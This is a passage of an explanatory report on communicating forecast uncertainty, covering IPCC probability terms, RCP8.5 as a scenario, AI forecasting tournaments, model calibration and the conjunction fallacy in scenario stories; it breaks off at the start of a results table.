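*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms. The researchers showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them reworded to balance the terms. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the verbal terms. Another could also open the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each term.

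The table helped only a little. The researchers counted a participant's range as consistent with the guidelines if it fell entirely within the official range. For "very likely", 3.1% of readers without the table and 6.0% of readers with it passed this test. Across the four main terms, the figures were 6.1% and 13.5%. The test is strict, since a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% fails it. But participants' best estimates also often fell outside the official ranges, erring toward 50%.

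Some of the sentences were confusing for other reasons. One reworded sentence used a double negative, calling it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". This may help explain why about half of the participants in both groups gave ranges for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the official range.

The same problem appears in many languages. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a summary by Budescu (2016), gives the number of valid responses as almost 11,000. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, and in every sample they interpreted the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see the words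 along with the IPCC's table, and others to see the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Putting the numbers in the sentence brought people's estimates significantly closer to the intended meaning, helped them distinguish the terms, and made interpretations more similar across languages.

However, some of the improvement may be copying, because someone who has just read "greater than 90%" can repeat that number when asked for one. The experiment gives good evidence that people accept a range more readily when it is next to the word than when it is in a table, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions as a result. The sentences also came from scientific reports, and people may read a chatbot's answer differently. Later experiments on assistants' hedges address this possibility.

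Another option is to redefine the words to match how people already use them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that people understood lists defined this way better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. According to Budescu's summary, the researchers derived ranges from American participants and tested them on Australian and British ones. Only about 40% of the Australian and British participants' estimates agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

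Even a reader who has memorized the table loses information. Suppose an analyst believes that one event has a 57% chance and another 78%. Both are "likely" under Directive 203, and a reader who takes the middle of the band will put each at 67.5%. This worsens each forecast's expected Brier score by the squared difference, about 0.011, compared with 0.245 and 0.172 without the rounding.

For rare events, using a probability word instead of a number barely changes the Brier score but can conceal large differences in expected loss. On the IPCC's scale, chances of 0.5% and 9% are both "very unlikely". A reader who takes each to be 5% adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score in either case. But for a bank that would lose $100 million if the event happened, the expected loss is $500,000 at 0.5% and $9 million at 9%.

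Rounding a forecast to the nearest category loses no accuracy if the forecaster's finer distinctions are only noise. One test is to round a long record of past forecasts this way and see whether their scores get worse. If they do, the finer distinctions contained information that the standard probability words leave out.

### Objections to numbers

Budescu observes that most people avoid exact probabilities because they can suggest false precision. For example, "There is a 37% chance of a recession" sounds as if someone had measured it. A forecaster can avoid this by saying "about 35%" or giving a range. Budescu recommends always printing a range next to the probability word and letting authors narrow it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)". A vague word is no more accurate than a rough number, and its vagueness is harder to notice. The people who approved the phrase "serious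 possibility" didn't know that it covered everything from 20% to 80%.

People also misread numbers. Someone who sees that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning may think the candidate will get 70% of the vote, or may treat the win as certain and feel deceived if the candidate loses. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest considering giving both numbers. An election forecaster could similarly write, "She has a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, and we expect her to get about 52% of the vote."

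Readers can misread probability words. Kent worried that if an analyst called an important event with a 30% chance "improbable", it would sound much more dismissive than the analyst intended. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret probability words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem.

The poets' best argument was that many readers want only a general impression and will ignore careful distinctions. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it. Such readers may get no more from "30%" than from "unlikely". But the number takes little effort to read, and it lets other readers compare risks or check the forecaster's record.

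### Projections, predictions and RCP8.5

Climate in 2100 depends partly on what governments and companies decide, and no one can assign reliable odds to decades of such decisions. Climate scientists therefore distinguish predictions from projections. A prediction forecasts what will happen, while a projection describes what would happen if, for example, greenhouse gas emissions followed a particular path. That path is a scenario, and the projected warming is a conditional forecast based on it.

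In 2013, the IPCC projected warming of 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. It gave a "likely" range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C. Such scenarios are not forecasts, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. That range is "likely" only if emissions follow RCP8.5. The IPCC gave no probability for the scenario, so nobody could use this projection to calculate the overall chance of 4.3°C of warming.

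Researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as the highest of four standard paths for climate modelers to use. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre. The path assumed no climate policy, and *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts it near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. That percentile only counts published scenarios, which researchers don't draw at random from all possible futures, so it doesn't mean there was a 10% chance of emissions at least that high.

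Many people nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", although other no-policy scenarios had much lower emissions, some as low as those of RCP4.5, one of the two middle paths. The mistake was easy to make because a world without climate policy sounds like one that carries on as before, and so like the outcome to expect. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modelers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. RCP8.5 also looked realistic because global emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50% in the decade before its publication. Emissions growth then flattened, and for the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5.

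The mistake affects how people judge climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues compare RCP8.5 with a new scenario based on current policies, which has a central estimate of 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If the world was heading for RCP8.5, policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 1.7°C. If it was heading for the average of the no-policy scenarios, which they consider a much easier baseline to justify, the reduction is about 0.7°C.

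Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that the label "business as usual" was incorrect for RCP8.5, which had "never been a likely outcome". McSweeney and colleagues also report that some scientists defended RCP8.5 because it was still consistent with the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, but matching past totals doesn't make a path the expected one for the rest of the century. The label is defensible if it means only that governments adopt no climate policies, but then it applies equally to scenarios with far lower emissions.

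Researchers also disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Two critics argued in 2017 that its fivefold increase in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely". Chris Smith, who worked on the replacement scenarios, thinks it was plausible in 2010 but that the world has since ruled it out by slowing the growth of emissions. Hausfather and colleagues are less sure that RCP8.5 itself was plausible but think emissions could have doubled. Even an improbable scenario can be useful, because some risks appear only at high levels of warming. Warming could also release more carbon dioxide and methane, so lower emissions could cause more warming than expected.

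In April 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues introduced seven new scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and described the old high emissions levels as "implausible". President Trump responded that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC doesn't develop the scenarios and that RCP8.5 was not a prediction. A scenario can become implausible without any forecast having failed. But people who presented RCP8.5 as the expected future were making a forecast, and the criticism is fair to them. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a 2025 Trump administration report made this more careful argument. It accepted that the IPCC doesn't claim its scenarios are forecasts, but complained that they are "often treated as such".

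The new scenarios are named for their emissions levels, such as "high" and "medium", which avoids the phrase "business as usual". But even experts can mislabel scenarios. In September 2026, a *New York Times* op-ed by the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather called the new scenarios "forecasts", months after Hausfather had criticized the misreading of RCP8.5. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) objected that climate scientists had issued no new forecasts.

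### What an assistant could adopt

The easiest practice to copy is putting a number next to every important probability word, because it requires no special knowledge from the user. An assistant can also put the condition in the same sentence as a conditional forecast and explain separately how good the evidence is. For the unemployment question, with invented figures, this might give:

> US unemployment is very unlikely (about a 3% chance) to exceed 10% before July 2028. If a recession begins in 2027, the chance is about 10%. These estimates are based on few past recessions, so trouble at several large banks could change them quickly.

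Kent describes how his office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide its future nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The accompanying text contained warnings, but the tables could become separated from it, so the office warned in red print across the tables themselves that they were based on assumptions and that nobody should use them without the full warnings. It also avoided calling such documents "estimates". Users may copy a scenario's tables out of a conversation, so an assistant that puts a warning in the scenario's title could repeat it in the heading of every table. It could also name the scenario after its main assumption, such as "Property crash in 2027".

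Directive 203 also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. This practice would also help in an assistant's longer answers, where a correct statistic can make the invented events around it look established. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. If an assistant hedged last month's published unemployment rate, readers would find it harder to spot its actual forecasts.

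Probability words on their own are less suitable, because they rely on writers and readers sharing a scale. US agencies must train their analysts in the standards every year and regularly review their reports. The IPCC prints its table in every report, yet the Illinois volunteers did little better when they could open that table with one click. An assistant's users usually have no table, and the model has probably learned "likely" from intelligence reports, climate reports and ordinary conversation. In separate work, researchers have measured how models interpret such words.

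Readers need training to interpret confidence labels too. A user who reads "50%, low confidence" may conclude that the event is less likely than 50%, when the writer meant that the estimate could easily move in either direction. An answer such as "I'd say 50%, but I've found only one poll, and it is two months old" avoids that mistake and gives the user an idea of what to look up next.

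## What forecasting tournaments show about AI accuracy and calibration

An assistant's estimate of "about a 3% chance" is worth acting on only if earlier estimates from the same source have matched outcomes. Researchers can now test this with records from forecasting tournaments, where AI systems compete with people. Most of the AI entrants are *forecasting systems*, which combine a language model with search, several runs and a procedure for producing a probability. Their strongest human rivals are *superforecasters*, people who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments.

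### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 questions in each round. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from templates using sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. For example, a question might be whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is today. The other half are *market questions*, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, the price of a bet serves as a probability, so if a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, traders put the chance at about 36%.

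The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the difference matters because dataset questions suit language models, which can quickly look up figures and work out how often something has happened before. Market questions more often require judgment about a one-off event.

The human benchmark comes from a single round of forecasts by 39 superforecasters in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003 on the 57 market questions from their round that have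 resolved. The superforecasters' adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, and a negative score means they beat the market.

The market averages only 0.077 on all the benchmark's market questions, so the superforecasters had harder questions than most. Without the adjustment, they would look worse than someone who copied the market price on typical questions. Dataset questions have no market price, so their difficulty has to be estimated from how participants did. In the institute's simulations, the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

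The leaderboard then converts the result to a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. Index values from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average question in the pool had become harder.

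### From a clear human lead to parity

*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that GPT-4 did not significantly outperform a constant forecast of 50% in a live tournament in 2023. In the first ForecastBench results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they could not.

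Superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models in early 2026. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, puts their lead at 0.017 points on the adjusted Brier score, where lower is better. That is about a year of AI progress at the recent rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Extending the trend gives parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

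In July 2026, the institute announced that the leading AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It had tested whether each system's score was consistent with equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the startup Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they conclude that a difference is real.

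High p-values don't prove that the scores are equal, and a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The 57 market questions count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, as much as their 521 dataset questions. Dominus calculates a 95% interval of −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters' adjusted market score and −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi's, so either could be clearly better than the other.

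Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, the first AI system to do so. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of superforecasters. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, but he was still citing the July comparison.

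### Professionals and bots on the same questions

In its own series, FutureEval, Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time, so it does not need to adjust for difficulty. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. According to Metaculus, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions, combined their forecasts into one, and compared it with the professionals' combined forecast.

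The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means that one team gave the outcome about 61% when the other gave it 50%. The table shows the bots' average score against the professionals, where a negative number means the professionals won. Wilson (2026) reported the latest figure on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

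| Tournament | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

For the first year, the bots showed no clear progress relative to the professionals. The gap then shrank from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. The further change to 0.26 is not statistically significant (p = 0.784). The spring result is precise enough to rule out another 20-point gap, but its interval still allows a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals.

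These figures are for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Individual professionals also did better than individual bots, though less clearly than before. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. This comparison slightly favors the bots, because the best of 274 entrants was probably lucky as well as good.

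Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. One came third in spring 2026, and another was leading the summer cup in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close. He works with the company whose bot came third.

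### Objections to the parity finding

The best-known critic is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Those forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

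Much of this objection does not apply to FutureEval, which uses fresh human forecasts and combines ten of them. In July, Good Judgment could still cite FutureEval in its favour, because the professionals had led by a large margin in the results published until then. The spring figures did not come out until 2 September, in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions, which is harder to answer. It notes that the "market questions" include whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which anyone can study with climate data. Its clients ask about new geopolitical risks for which there is little data, and neither tournament shows how AI systems do on those.

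Another objection is that with so many systems competing, one could beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected this to happen "given enough evaluations". If 100 systems were all slightly worse than people, the luckiest might still get a better score. FutureEval guards against this by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and testing it on another. ForecastBench uses the same questions to pick the leader and to score it, so the leader's score probably overstates its accuracy a little.

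#### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could therefore score well by repeating that price, and the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus measured how much the price helped by comparing models that the institute had run both with and without it. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

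Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, he found that 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The adjusted scores he tested use the market price on the due date, which no participant saw, though he describes the entries as losing to the price participants saw. The due-date price was somewhat more accurate than that earlier price. Measured against the earlier price, about a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard score better than the market.

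Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market significantly. Dominus thinks it is fair to omit the correction because other people had singled out both before he ran his tests. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for a high score on largely the same questions.

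The parity finding still stands, since the superforecasters saw the market prices too. One wrote of a question, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But the prices change what parity means, because both the AI systems and the superforecasters started from a good forecast, and the benchmark mostly measures whether they improved on it. Users often ask assistants about things that no market covers.

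Other studies hide market prices from the AI. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) blocked prediction-market sites and let eight recent models research questions as of 1 July 2026. On 54 questions with a matching market on Polymarket, a large betting site, the leading models roughly equalled the market, and the best three did slightly better. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 of their models trailed Polymarket. Their best model had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for the market. These scores are higher than standard Brier scores because they add up the errors for every possible answer. Ye and colleagues tested older models, limited them to a news archive, and left out questions on which the market already gave the right answer a probability near 100%. Any of these choices could explain why the two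 studies' results differ.

Superforecasters may still have an advantage over markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Sixteen races on one day are weak evidence, because the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in several Democrats who won, and a national swing toward one party can make many such forecasts right at once. Good Judgment also reports a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices.

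#### Leaked outcomes

Wang and colleagues ran their tests after the events, as did Ye and colleagues, so the answers could have leaked. Wang and colleagues used questions from after the models' training data ended, but a search could still return a page that had been updated since. To catch such pages, they had a second model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, check the dates of web pages. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful check of 3,087 pages found 14 that the second model had let through even though they contained later information.

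That is a rate of about 0.5%. If an agent read 20 such pages for each question, roughly one question in eleven would involve a page containing later information, though not necessarily the answer. A leak of this size could help explain a narrow win over the market but not the whole benefit of research. ForecastBench and FutureEval don't have this problem, because their participants forecast events that haven't happened yet.

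### Why a good Brier score does not prove calibration

The tournaments rank forecasters by accuracy, which depends on more than calibration. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts, one of which measures calibration. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability in one group, so that group k has nₖ forecasts of probability fₖ, and let oₖ be the share of its events that happened. If N is the total number of forecasts and o the share of all events that happened, then

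Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

*Resolution* measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* depends only on the events and is highest when half of them happen.

In the invented record of 180 forecasts from earlier, the only miscalibrated group was the 50 forecasts of 90%, of which 70% came true, so the calibration error is (50/180) × 0.2², or 0.011. Overall, 80 of the 180 events happened, which makes the uncertainty 0.247, and the resolution is 0.070. The Brier score is 0.011 − 0.070 + 0.247 = 0.188. Someone who said 44% every time would have perfect calibration but a worse score, 0.247. The overconfident forecaster scores better because her forecasts distinguish more likely events from less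 likely ones, but a user who relied on her 90% forecasts would still be misled.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports these parts for Claude Opus on Polymarket questions from after its training data ended. The model saw only the question and could not search. Its calibration error was 0.012, its resolution 0.034 and the uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, and perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.012. The larger weakness was that they did little to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not.

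A model's probability estimates can also be badly calibrated but still useful for ranking. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a model that chose open mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of resolving each one. On 87 problems, its average estimate was 62%, and it succeeded in 10%. Yet if you picked one problem it had solved and one it hadn't, there was a 71% chance that it had given the solved one the higher estimate. Someone with limited computing time could use the ranking to decide what to try first. But as probabilities, the estimates were less accurate than always saying 50%, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. The gap between 62% and 10% alone implies a score of at least 0.26. These were forecasts about the model's own abilities, so they don't show that it would be as overconfident about elections.

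### How well calibrated are current models?

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort forecasts into groups, usually ten, and take the average gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened. In the record of 180 forecasts, the error would be (50/180) × 0.2, or about 0.06.

Wang and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.058 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were about equally accurate. Their test had 287 questions, or about 29 per group if the forecasts were evenly spread. With groups that small, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an error of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore consistent with excellent calibration, while Claude's probably reflects a real problem. Users can't tell from this average error whether a model's probabilities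 are too extreme or too cautious, so they can't correct for it without seeing the results for each group.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four AI agents forecast the tournament's 104 matches before they took place. All four were underconfident, meaning the teams they favored won more often than they predicted. Their calibration errors on favorites were 0.068 for Gemini, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for ChatGPT and 0.116 for Claude. Gemini had the lowest error but the worst Brier score. However, favorites also won more often than the betting odds implied, so the agents may have been sensibly cautious in a tournament with few upsets.

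Earlier models had a reputation for overconfidence. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 300 questions from the betting site Kalshi, in which leading models of the time were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than always forecasting the average rate. That study and GPT-4's failure in 2023 are better evidence about earlier models than about current ones. The 2026 results show no consistent bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence. They differ by model and by type of question, and most come from a few hundred events.

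System builders disagree about whether AI forecasts still need correcting. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it doesn't adjust its forecasts because current models are broadly well calibrated. But Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots adjust theirs, and also set a minimum and a maximum. A minimum prevents a disastrous score when something very unlikely happens. It also removes information about rare events, since a bot that never goes below 2%, for example, gives the same answer for a 1 in 50 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance.

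### What carries over to an ordinary chat

Tournament entrants are set up differently from the assistant that someone might ask whether to expect a recession. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. xAI took a simpler approach, but still averaged eight forecasts from a model with search tools. Both started from a resolvable question, which chat users rarely supply.

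Metaculus's own bots are closer to a general assistant. Each uses one ordinary model with a standard prompt, which contains the question, its exact criteria, today's date and a summary of the news. The prompt also includes an instruction to write a brief scenario for each outcome and a reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". One of these simple bots came first in early 2025 and another came second in the following quarter, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten and only one made the top 20.

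Metaculus estimates that good *scaffolding*, the software around a model that organizes its research and combines its answers, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized systems, and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. A lag of this size will soon disappear if progress continues, but the estimate is for a general model that has been asked for a careful forecast, and a quick answer without any research could be much worse.

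Searching for information measurably improves AI forecasts. Without search, the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), only slightly better than the score of about 0.216 from applying the average rate to every question. Search improved all eight models in Wang and colleagues' study, and the gain closely tracked the number of pages a model read. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate without search, read less than one page per question and gained less than the models that read the most. An assistant that can search may therefore still forecast with little or no research.

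False memories can harm a model's forecasts more than missing information. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false memories of related past events were the main factor associated with disagreement between models' forecasts and market prices. Wang and colleagues' agents also made mistakes when they had good evidence. They gave more weight to unofficial reports than to newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a forecast of 50%.

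A user may also ask weeks later whether the forecast has changed. Ye and colleagues had 12 models forecast the same events on several dates, with access to the news up to each date. Between the first and last third of an event's life, the models' average error fell by about 10%, from 0.670 to 0.606, while the market's fell by about 27%, from 0.597 to 0.438. The market may have improved more partly because traders had information from outside the news archive. The models improved most when there was the most new evidence, which suggests that they were responding to the news and not just guessing again. Giving them notes from their previous forecast made research more efficient but improved the scores of only six of the 12.

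*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found that models changed their forecasts too little after a news story, compared with human forecasters. The study tested only small open models, so it is weak evidence about the assistants people use now. Bigger revisions also aren't always better. Good Judgment recalls that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices swung toward an end to US interest rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

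The tournaments provide the least evidence about forecasts of the distant future. FutureEval's questions resolve within a few months, so even a perfect record would be only indirect evidence of how well AI systems can forecast US unemployment before July 2028. A sound 3% forecast for that question depends on how often rare crises occur over long periods, which short tournaments seldom test. A good record on unconditional questions also doesn't guarantee good conditional forecasts, which Alexander says AI systems were weak at about a year ago.

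AI progress seems especially hard for both people and AI to forecast. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias. These errors aren't independent, though, because one mistaken view of how fast AI is improving would distort many forecasts at once. Alexander also notes that some experts doubt there is a problem at all.

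In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, several systems had roughly matched it. Bastani and colleagues' simple extrapolation of past scores, which gave a date of November 2026, was much closer. An assistant asked about the future of AI might do well to report such a trend alongside its own estimate, and to mention that forecasts in this field have tended to underestimate the pace of progress.

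## Experiments that compare stories about the future with direct forecasts

Tournament organizers make every entrant state a probability. In a chat, an assistant may instead describe how events could unfold and leave the user to guess how likely that is. Some arithmetic helps with the guess. Suppose a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that everything happens as told is

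0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. A reader who goes by how plausible each step sounds might put the story at 80%, nearly five times too high. For the whole story to have an even chance, each step would need a chance of about 92%.

The multiplication only works if each step's chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Heavy bank losses are unlikely in an ordinary year but likely after a property crash, so someone who multiplies the ordinary-year chances can make almost any story look impossible. The 17% is the chance of the whole story, not of its ending, which could also come about in other ways.

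### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable, because the detailed version comes true only if the plain one does. People often judge the detailed version more probable anyway, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. In a 1983 article, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described experiments that tested for this error in predictions about the coming year.

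In April 1982, they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in 1983. Half rated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half rated the chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The average answer was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

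Professionals made the same error. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. On average, one group put the chance of a complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%. The average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in US oil consumption, and 0.36% for the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

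Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for cause and effect together. They tested the role of causal links by asking 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of the students, 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. In another group, asked about a heart attack in one man and the age of a second, unrelated man, only 29% made this error.

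Critics say that people may misread the question. Someone who sees both statements about the heart attack might take the shorter one to mean that the man is 55 or younger. But this can't explain the Istanbul result because, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement. Critics also note that "probability" has several meanings in everyday speech. The error is much less common when researchers ask how many people fit each description instead of how probable it is. Researchers disagree about whether the change in wording removes an ambiguity or just makes it easier to see that one group contains the other.

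The Istanbul experiment also doesn't show which group was wrong. Forecasters who read only about a break in relations may have overlooked an invasion of Poland as a possible cause, in which case 0.14% was too low and the scenario corrected an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities, because this favors outcomes that result from a chain of likely steps. For example, a careful plan's success is easy to describe as a story, but the plan could fail for any of dozens of separate reasons, each unlikely.

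Simply imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment conducted with 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning tended to predict that he would, while those who imagined Gerald Ford winning were more certain of a Ford victory. Earlier studies had attributed similar effects to the causes people think of when they explain how something could happen. Carroll proposed that an event seems more likely once it is easy to imagine.

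In a later experiment, people who imagined having the symptoms of a disease gave themselves a higher chance of catching it than people who only read a description did. Users of an assistant mostly read its scenarios, so the effect on them may be weaker. The experiments on people give a good reason to expect that scenarios will raise some readers' estimates, but they don't show by how much.

### ChatGPT's stories about 2022

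Researchers have also tested whether language models predict the future better when they write stories about it. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Both models' training data ended in September 2021, and the questions were about 2022.

For the Oscars, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two helpers entered each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

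| Award and winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
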